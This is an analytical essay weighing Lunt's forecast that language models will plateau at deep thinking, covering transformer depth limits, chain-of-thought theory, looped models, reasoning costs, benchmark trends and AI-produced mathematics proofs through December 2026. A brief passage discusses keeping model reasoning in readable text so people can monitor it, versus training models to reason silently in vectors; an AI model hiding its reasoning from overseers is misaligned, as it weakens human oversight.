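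In real models, depth grows much more slowly than size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated that one pass of Google's Gemma 3 1B involves at most 4,490 operations in sequence, and one pass of the 27-billion-parameter version at most 11,662. The larger model has about 27 times as many parameters, but its depth limit is only 2.6 times as high. If it writes 2,000 tokens, the limit rises to about 23 million. They also found that a mixture of experts probably has less depth than an ordinary network, so the way of adding width that needs the least compute adds no steps.

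As *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) recounts, several groups, including Merrill and Sabharwal, have shown that a model with a fixed number of layers can solve tasks of any depth if it can write a long enough chain of thought. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues (2024) proved that if a circuit of T gates solves a problem, a transformer can solve it by writing about T tokens, one for the value of each gate. At each step, the transformer looks back to find the values that feed into the next gate. Its width has to grow only with the logarithm of the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that if the number of written tokens can grow as a fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

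Rule 110, a procedure that turns one row of ones and zeros into the next, shows how much repeated passes can save. To find one cell 672 rows down, a model can work row by row, writing out 672², or 451,584, cells and using three cells from the previous row to determine each one. A table that gave the answer in a single lookup would need 2^1345 entries.

These theorems show that repeated passes can avoid the fixed depth limit of a single pass, but like the universal approximation theorem, they don't show that training will find suitable weights. A model that makes a mistake in one cell of Rule 110 will probably get later cells wrong too. If each of the 451,584 cells had a one-in-a-million chance of error, the whole calculation would be free of errors only 64% of the time.

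### The dispute over working memory

Lunt, by contrast, wrote in his post that a model starts each new token with its working memory "completely wiped". If so, only the written text would connect one pass to the next.

Several commenters objected that a transformer keeps far more than that. Radford Neal explained that attention can bring in the outputs of earlier tokens' layers, not just the tokens themselves. The software normally stores the keys and values for attention in the KV cache to avoid recalculating them. If a layer computes something about the tenth token and adds it to that token's vector, attention in the next layer can use it when processing the eleventh token and every later token.

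Lunt replied that the cache holds the layers' outputs but not the values inside the feed-forward layers, which are wider. Neal agreed but pointed out that these values depend entirely on the layer's input, so the network can recalculate them without losing information. A feed-forward layer has only one or two stages, so there isn't much to recalculate.

Lunt then narrowed his claim to repeated work. He imagined a layer that finds weak evidence that a text is about politics but doesn't pass this on because other information takes priority. When the next token is "Trump", the same layer has to start from nothing, whereas in a brain the relevant area might already be slightly active.

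This narrower claim is correct, but repetition is less of a drawback than it seems. An ordinary transformer runs every layer for every token, so recognising politics twice takes no more time than recognising it once. The more serious drawback is that information can only move up through the layers. A new token's pass can use an earlier token's result only in layers above the one that produced it. If layer 90 of GPT-3 produces a result, later tokens can use it in the remaining six layers but not in the first 90. Lunt made a similar point when he said that neighbouring layers would both need to be able to recognise politics, and the experiments with two-fact questions suggest that this restriction is a handicap.

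The output of the last layer can return to the first layer only as a written token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, one token can carry at most about 16 bits. The vector it replaces has 12,288 numbers, which take up nearly 200,000 bits at 16 bits each. Lunt was wrong that the model forgets its earlier work, but each token carries little information from the end of one pass to the start of the next. A model can carry more forward by writing more tokens.

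Kokotajlo replied to the section of the post headed *Why the Architecture of LLMs Makes Them Bad at Deep Thinking*, arguing that chain of thought was "probably sufficient" if models had enough training in using it. If it wasn't, he thought recurrent designs might start to be competitive in the next few years, and that companies would invest heavily in them once they recognised the bottleneck. He expected all this to happen within the next decade. Lunt answered that new architectures were necessary but that adding recurrence alone would not be enough. He thought that each deep problem needs its own compute-intensive search, and that models barely search even when they write out their reasoning.

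That answer shifts the argument away from the network's shape, because if adding recurrence isn't enough, the missing steps between layers can't be the whole problem.

### Looped and recurrent models

A looped model sends its vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Running 24 layers four times gives as many steps as a 96-layer model, with a quarter of the weights. A fact stored once is available on every pass, so the model doesn't need separate copies for the first and second steps of a question.

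Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025) trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters that can repeat its central layers a variable number of times. Its scores on reasoning tests improved with more repetitions, until it used about as much computation as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters. Ouro, another looped family from 2025, has models of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. Its developers reported that these matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters on many tests. They also found that looping helped a model use its knowledge but did not increase how much it could store, which makes sense because looping adds no parameters.

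Looping saves more memory than arithmetic. Ouro normally runs its layers four times, so its larger model does about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 10 billion parameters. If it performs as well as a 12-billion-parameter model, it saves only a modest amount of computation. Looped models would support Lunt's claim that less limited architectures will get further for the same money only if they outperformed ordinary models at equal computing cost, including training, and at a much larger scale than Ouro's.

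Other designs carry information back in different ways. Some recurrent models pass a state from each token to the next within a layer. Shibo Hao and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a transformer should feed its final vector straight back in as the next input, without turning it into a word. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' analysis allows a rough comparison, here for 96 layers and 2,000 tokens:

| Design | Longest sequence of layer-sized steps | What returns to the first layer |
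|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one pass | 96 | Nothing |
| Recurrent across tokens, reading 2,000 tokens | 2,096 | Nothing |
| Transformer writing 2,000 tokens | 192,000 | One token per pass |
| Transformer feeding back 2,000 vectors | 192,000 | One full vector per pass |

Recurrence across tokens adds far fewer steps than writing out tokens does, because each layer's state passes only to the same layer at the next token. It also did not solve the birth-year questions, where Allen-Zhu found that linear models, which use this kind of recurrence, and several hybrids of linear models and transformers did no better than transformers. Feeding a whole vector back into the model adds as many steps as writing does and can carry much more information at each step.

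But such models are hard to train. An ordinary transformer can process thousands of positions at once during training because every token in the text is already available. If each input depends on the previous pass's final vector, the passes have to run one after another. GPT-3's training texts were 2,048 tokens long, so full feedback would turn one parallel pass into 2,048 consecutive ones and leave graphics chips idle for much of that time.

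The error signal also has to travel back through every repetition. If each repetition weakened the signal by 10%, about 0.003% of it would remain after 100 repetitions, and if each strengthened it by 10%, it would grow almost 14,000-fold. Designers can keep the signal closer to a constant strength. The software also has to store the intermediate values from each repetition or recalculate them.

Ordinary transformers may have more unused depth than these comparisons suggest. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* reports that adding a simple extra training target let models complete at least five times as many steps without writing them down, so their earlier limit came from their training, not their number of layers. This weakens the case for a new architecture, at least for problems that fit within the layers a model already has.

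Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that developers may want to avoid recurrent designs because people can read a chain of thought but can't easily read a vector. A company that keeps its model's reasoning in text for this reason would give up some efficiency.

### How long the reasoning has to be

Written reasoning has its own scaling problem, because harder inputs need more of it. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) proves lower limits on its length for a simplified model of a transformer. The paper assumes that, wherever the input is split in two, the model can produce each token using only a fixed number of bits summarising the first part and a fixed number of that part's tokens.

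Under this assumption, there are three tasks for which the number of tokens a model must write grows at least in proportion to the size of the input. The first is deciding whether a list has more ones than zeros. The second is deciding whether any two numbers in a list combine with the last one to make a multiple of a given number. The third is deciding whether a map has a route between two points.

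In the proof, Tomlinson and colleagues look for two inputs that the model confuses. If the summary has a bits, there are only 2^a possible summaries, so in any set of more than 2^a first parts, at least two have the same summary. They choose the first parts so that the model also picks out the same tokens from both, which means it can't tell them apart, even though some ending gives them different correct answers. Each written token gives the model another chance to distinguish the two inputs, but they show that it can keep failing until the number of written tokens grows in line with the input's length.

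A majority vote is in TC0, so under the earlier theory a single pass should be able to handle it. The result for counting ones and zeros differs because Tomlinson and colleagues assume that real models communicate much less in the summary than their width would allow. A running count of a million votes takes only 20 bits, and a GPT-3 vector has room for thousands of times as much, so extra width could help with this task if training taught the model to use it.

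Their experiments are consistent with this. GPT-5.2's reasoning grew roughly in proportion to the input on all three tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote even more. Some of this reasoning may have been unnecessary, but performance fell substantially when the researchers limited it too tightly. For some other tasks, the reasoning doesn't have to grow with the whole input. Following a chain of pointers, in which each entry gives the location of the next, takes a number of tokens that depends on the length of the chain.

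Longer reasoning can't make a problem tractable if it really is exponential, as Lunt believes curing cancer is. Tomlinson and colleagues note that, unless P equals NP, no chain of thought of polynomial length can solve NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as every problem in NP.

### The price of thinking for longer

For problems that a reasonable number of steps can solve, writing is usually much cheaper than widening the network. Producing T tokens with a network of N parameters, n layers and a width of w takes about

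2NT + 2nwT²

arithmetic operations. The first term is the cost of running the weights, and the second is the cost of looking back at the earlier text. For GPT-3's dimensions, and assuming as before that a dollar buys 10^18 operations, the costs are:

| Tokens written | Layers crossed in sequence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 192,000 | $0.0007 |
| 100,000 | 9.6 million | $0.06 |
| 1 million | 96 million | $2.70 |
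| 10 million | 960 million | $240 |

Looking back at earlier text takes more than half of the computation once the text reaches about 150,000 tokens. Beyond that, ten times as much reasoning takes nearly 100 times as much computation. GPT-3 itself couldn't reason at this length because it could read only 2,048 tokens at once, but later models can read far more. Designs in which each new token looks at only part of the earlier text also reduce the computation spent looking back.

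A 2,000-token answer from a network 100 times as wide as GPT-3 would cost about $7. For the same money, a network of GPT-3's size could generate about 1.6 million tokens. Training the wider network could cost as much as $360 trillion, and using the narrower one avoids most of that expense. Training a model to reason well also costs money, but the amount would have to be enormous to change this comparison.

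The price per token is probably too low in both cases. Baherwani and colleagues point out that writing is limited by how fast chips can fetch numbers from memory, while reading a prompt is limited mainly by arithmetic. To write one token for one user, the chips must fetch nearly all of an ordinary network's weights, which leaves much of their arithmetic capacity unused. Companies reduce this waste by serving many users together. The waste also gives them a commercial reason to prefer models that write less, and Baherwani and colleagues expect developers to deliberately train models to reason silently.

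Spending more on chips allows many chains of written reasoning to run at once, but each one still takes about as long. Jev answers in about 0.2 seconds, whereas at 50 tokens a second, 4,000 tokens of reasoning take 80 seconds and 1.6 million take almost nine hours. A laboratory looking for a cancer drug could easily wait that long, but a program making hundreds of small decisions could not.

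## Has the predicted plateau appeared?

No absolute plateau had appeared by December 2026. Language models kept improving through 2025 and 2026, and in the autumn of 2026 AI companies published proofs of mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Mathematicians have not finished checking these proofs. Lunt's deadline is the end of 2027, so any judgment of the prediction before then is provisional.

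### Four predictions and their grades so far

Lunt made about twenty predictions, on subjects ranging from humanoid robots to AI companions. Four of them bear on the plateau.

| Prediction for the end of 2027 | Provisional grade, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| People broadly acknowledge that language models are plateauing and discuss what will replace them | Not so far |
| AI generates no important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident | Probably wrong in mathematics, open elsewhere |
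| Models still reason in text | Right so far, as far as outsiders can tell |
| Most progress comes from memory, reasoning and agency, not from greater general intelligence | Plausible, but hard to test |

Lunt, commenting as talelore, conceded that the first prediction was "somewhat ambiguous". Part of it has come true, since well-known sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus discuss what should replace language models. But there is no broad agreement that the models have stalled. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson calls 2026 "pretty clearly the last year" of research in mathematics and theoretical computer science as he has known it.

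The prediction about text has not been tested much yet. In *AI 2027*, companies switch to reasoning in vectors in March 2027, so the two forecasts don't diverge until then. Lunt also said he wouldn't be shocked if the switch happened by 2027.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected to the fourth prediction. He thinks that better reasoning and staying on a task for longer are themselves increases in general intelligence. If he is right, the two things the prediction contrasts can't be separated. Lifland also expected most of Lunt's list to come true in his own median forecast, because he had regarded *AI 2027* as faster than the most likely scenario. Many of the predictions therefore can't be used to tell which side is right, even when they come true.

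### Benchmark scores since 2025

The broadest measure is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 to 15 points a year that Epoch AI gives for the period since 2024. If there were a plateau, the best score would level off.

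Scores changed far more on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems with known answers. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Between the two scores, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, so the scores come from different versions of the test. But the corrections can't explain much of the increase. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a model that scored 5% would have solved only about 9% of the rest.

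Lunt expected good scores, because he thinks tests mostly reward recall and the reuse of known insights. Results on unsolved problems are better evidence, since the solutions can't be in the training data.

### Proofs of open problems

The first prominent claim of this kind was wrong. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that the man who runs the list had missed. He explained that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. Lunt had warned about this confusion of reuse with discovery.

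By the middle of 2026 the claims were stronger. Zvi reports in *AI #170* that an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. He also reports that a Google DeepMind system solved nine open Erdős problems. Marcus tried to find fault with OpenAI's proof but failed, according to Zvi. Anthropic's Mythos model could also solve the unit distance problem, sometimes with a different argument.

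On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most results came from one fixed procedure and took, on average, the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

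Lunt's phrase "except by accident" might cover a single lucky proof, but it does not fit a fixed procedure that produces hundreds of results well, even if the procedure fails on most of the problems. Lunt has also said that he would give an AI credit only for what it did by itself. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, which would meet that condition. But Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who thinks people should treat this as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results.

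### What checking has found

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to one sign error, which broke an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. Accounts differ on whether outside experts or OpenAI's own audit found the mistake. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The withdrawal rate is very low, but it is weak evidence of how many errors remain, because reviewing hundreds of specialised papers takes a long time.

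Many of the results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the larger group that has no Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

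Some of the papers are hard for people to check. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but a person still has to confirm that it proves the statement people care about. In September OpenAI had published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Anders Hansen of Cambridge University and colleagues found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, and that OpenAI suggested its models may have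 found two distinct proofs.

Two announcements in late 2026 concern the theory of hard problems on which Lunt relied. In October OpenAI claimed to have disproved the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. It holds that the number of steps needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* lists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped originate the hypothesis, among the people examining the claim. They stress that taking part does not mean they certify the result.

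Lunt treated every problem without a polynomial-time method as exponential. If the disproof holds, 3-SAT takes less than exponential time, although the time could still be enormous. The disproof would not show that P equals NP. In December, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* still described the result as a claim.

In November Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, are different. Computer scientists have long regarded this as a warm-up for P versus NP. The proofs concern the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers with n rows. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that Anthropic's proof requires any circuit of additions and multiplications for the permanent to have a size of at least about

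e^(c·(log n)^(4/3))

where c is a positive constant. This eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, though it is far below exponential growth. Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checking programs, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). But Anthropic acknowledged when it published the proof that no human mathematician had checked it.

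OpenAI then claimed that the number of multiplications needed to multiply two n-by-n tables must grow at least as fast as n^2.25, whereas many experts had expected something close to n². In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) was more surprised that an AI could prove such a limit than by the number. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) points out that the Lean proof covers a narrower case than the paper, because it leaves out circuits that use division. The result doesn't offer a faster method for graphics chips, so it wouldn't reduce the computation that wide networks need.

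People have paid more attention to one result, a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an 18-year-old question about the limits of quantum computers. A researcher at a start-up proved it using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports that Aaronson considers the proof correct, although he doesn't fully understand it, and that a group of leading researchers explained the result.

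It would be surprising if all of these results failed. Lunt could still say that the models combined existing techniques and had no deep insight, but that defence weakens as the problems get older and more famous. According to Root.cz, several of the November results share a new framework based on the geometry of tensors (tables of numbers with any number of dimensions). If mathematicians confirm that the framework is new and useful, it would be a good example of what Lunt called a "critical insight". In *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3*, he expected impressive progress in the coming years but not novel research.

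Success in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, also doesn't show that a language model could cure cancer.

### Research that people rejected or disputed

Results outside mathematics fit Lunt's view better. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and newer models have come out since, but these results match Lunt's prediction of competent execution and poor research.

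In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), in The New York Times, reports that a Copenhagen group had studied the system for four years and that the group says it shared its findings with Claude. If so, much of the insight may have come from the group. The dispute shows how hard it is to apply Lunt's test when people and models work together.

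There is also evidence for his claim that models can't learn while they work. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. A person would normally improve with practice, but as of July, Epoch AI had seen little evidence that the systems did.

Lunt's own experiment with board games began as a reader's suggestion. In his second post, Lunt had proposed testing models on randomly generated games, but he thought they would so obviously fail that there was no point in running the test. A commenter suggested a simpler version, in which models and people would play a few invented games against one another. In the pilot that followed, with a win worth one point and a draw half a point, the scores out of ten were:

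| Games | Humans | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (Connect 4 and a new relative) | 5 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Middling (Go on a small board and a new relative) | 9 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Complex (chess and a new relative) | 9.5 | 8 | 4 | 2.5 |

As Lunt predicted, the humans did better relative to GPT-5 as the games got harder. The evidence is weaker for his prediction that successive models would differ less on complex games than on simple ones. The gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5 was 7 points on the simple games, 9 on the middling ones and 5.5 on the complex ones. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, scores improved by about the same amount at every level (5, 4 and 4 points). But GPT-5 had a perfect score on the simple games, so its improvement there might be larger than the scores show.

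*LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3* describes a game in which GPT-4.1 lost its queen to an opponent who had only a king left. The humans blundered early but often worked out a strategy during the game and recovered. Lunt thought a fairer test would let each player play each game 100 times, because people would improve and the models wouldn't.

### Which change produced the gains?

Companies don't publish the width or depth of their leading closed models, so outsiders can only infer what caused the improvement. A new model may have more parameters, better data, more reinforcement learning and more time to reason, all at once.

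Comparisons between ordinary models and reasoning models give some evidence about the plateau. *Measuring General Intelligence* (2025) introduces gg-bench, a set of games that a language model invented. The opponents are programs that learned each game by playing against themselves, much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go. Ordinary models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given only the rules and the current position, won 7 to 9% of the time. The reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 won 31 to 36%. DeepSeek trained R1 from DeepSeek-V3 without changing the number of layers or the width, so at least in that case the ability to reason at length did not come from a wider network.

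Lunt's scores show a similar jump. Over all six games, GPT-4.1 improved on GPT-4o by only 2 points out of 30, while GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.1 by 13. GPT-5 was the only one of the four OpenAI models that reasoned in text before each move. The mathematics results also used a lot of computation per problem. OpenAI says its model worked on Navier–Stokes for about 88 hours. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem estimated the cost at about $15 million while accusing OpenAI of using their ideas, which OpenAI denies. If the figure is roughly right, this one problem cost about as much as training a network of GPT-3's size on 15 trillion tokens, the kind of expense Lunt expected from deep thinking. The average mathematics result cost far less.

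### GPT-4.5, the test of size

The clearest example of growth in size is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and called its largest model yet. OpenAI did not train it to reason at length before answering. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote at the time that each increase of 0.5 in the version number meant about ten times as much compute for pretraining, the initial training on text. If OpenAI had put all the extra compute into a wider network and proportionately more text, GPT-4.5 would have been only about 1.8 times as wide as GPT-4.

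OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), compared it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |

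GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, so extra size still helped. It also answered far more factual questions correctly than o3-mini, a small model that reasons in text, as one would expect if parameters mainly provide storage. But on mathematics, o3-mini got more than twice as many answers right as GPT-4.5.

GPT-4.5 also cost much more to use, at $150 per million output tokens, compared with $10 for GPT-4o and $4.40 for o3-mini. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service in July, because GPT-4.1 offered similar or better performance on many tasks at a much lower cost.

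This is a relative plateau of the kind Lunt described. However, the winning approach was a transformer that writes out its reasoning, a technique Lunt had called a hack, so the case doesn't support his claim that language models would lose to a different architecture. It also doesn't show the effect of width alone, since OpenAI has not said whether it made GPT-4.5 wider, deeper or both.

The scaling of pretraining continued after GPT-4.5. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, attributed its improvement to better pretraining and post-training, and said there were "no walls in sight". The same month, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models could do, and that the field was returning to an age of research. Both had a commercial interest in their claims,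 since Vinyals had a product to promote and Sutskever had a rival company built on new research. Their statements are compatible, because pretraining can keep improving models without transforming them.

### The argument from trend

One commenter argued that Lunt's case needed to outweigh the evidence of a steady trend. The commenter used estimates by METR, a research organisation, of the length of task that models can complete, measured by how long it takes a skilled person. On the commenter's figures, this length had doubled every seven months for early models and every 4.2 months since o1. The commenter also said that people had wrongly predicted many times since GPT-2 that progress would stall, often because of supposed flaws in the architecture, and that even sound proofs usually show only that a model can't do something in one particular way.

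The commenter's last point fits the theory that fixed depth limits what a model can do in a single pass, but not what it can do by writing out its steps. The failed forecasts are also a reason to doubt any new one, though they can't show that the trend will last. Every trend of this kind ends eventually, even if earlier forecasts of its end were wrong.

Lunt replied that models could improve steeply on such tests while making almost no progress in deep thinking. He also gives little weight to extrapolation because breakthroughs come at irregular intervals. He noted that in 1902 the astronomer Simon Newcomb dismissed heavier-than-air flight as impractical, and the Wright brothers flew the next year. His account of the board games allows models to keep improving "up to a point" before they plateau.

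This makes his view consistent with rapid progress but also hard to refute. Because he doesn't say exactly where the point lies, he can always place it a little beyond the latest result. He did give some indications, such as novel research and programming that requires new ideas. If the proofs of 2026 hold up, models have done novel research in at least one field, and he would have to move the point or argue that mathematics is a special case.

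### How new would a new architecture have to be?

Even if language models do stall, the delay might be short. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, written in 2026, Scott Alexander asks how large a change would be needed and how often such changes happen. He counts nine years since the transformer and sixteen since modern deep learning. He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, the chance that the next change comes within s years is

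s / (s + t)

With t = 9, the chance reaches 50% after nine years and 25% after three. For a change as large as deep learning, the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. Alexander concludes that someone who thinks human-level AI needs a new paradigm should still take seriously the possibility that it will arrive within three to five years.

The same formula gives a 25% chance that the next change as large as the transformer will take more than 27 years. The answer also depends heavily on the choice of landmark. The formula gives even odds that the missing idea will arrive within two years if it is only as big an advance as chain of thought, which Alexander dates to 2024, but within 59 years if it is as fundamental as the multi-layer network, which he dates to 1967. It isn't obvious which landmark to compare with the online learning that Lunt wants.

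Lunt guessed that a superhuman coder would arrive in 2050, though he considered the number essentially worthless. The formula gives about a 73% chance of another change as large as the transformer by then, but that change might not be the right one. In the comments, he dismissed the Lindy effect as very weak evidence that anyone with direct knowledge of the problem could ignore.

Alexander also expects companies to exploit a new design quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he attributes most of that time to building up scale, and the data centres now exist. He suggests that new paradigms have let scaling continue in the past when an older approach became inefficient. A company whose progress stalled would try the proposals it already had, lose a few months, and continue from about the same level.

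This is plausible for a design that runs well on existing chips. But Lunt thinks recurrent networks might need hardware that doesn't separate memory from computation. He also estimates a millionfold shortage of computing power, which a new design would remove only if it were far more efficient than he assumes.
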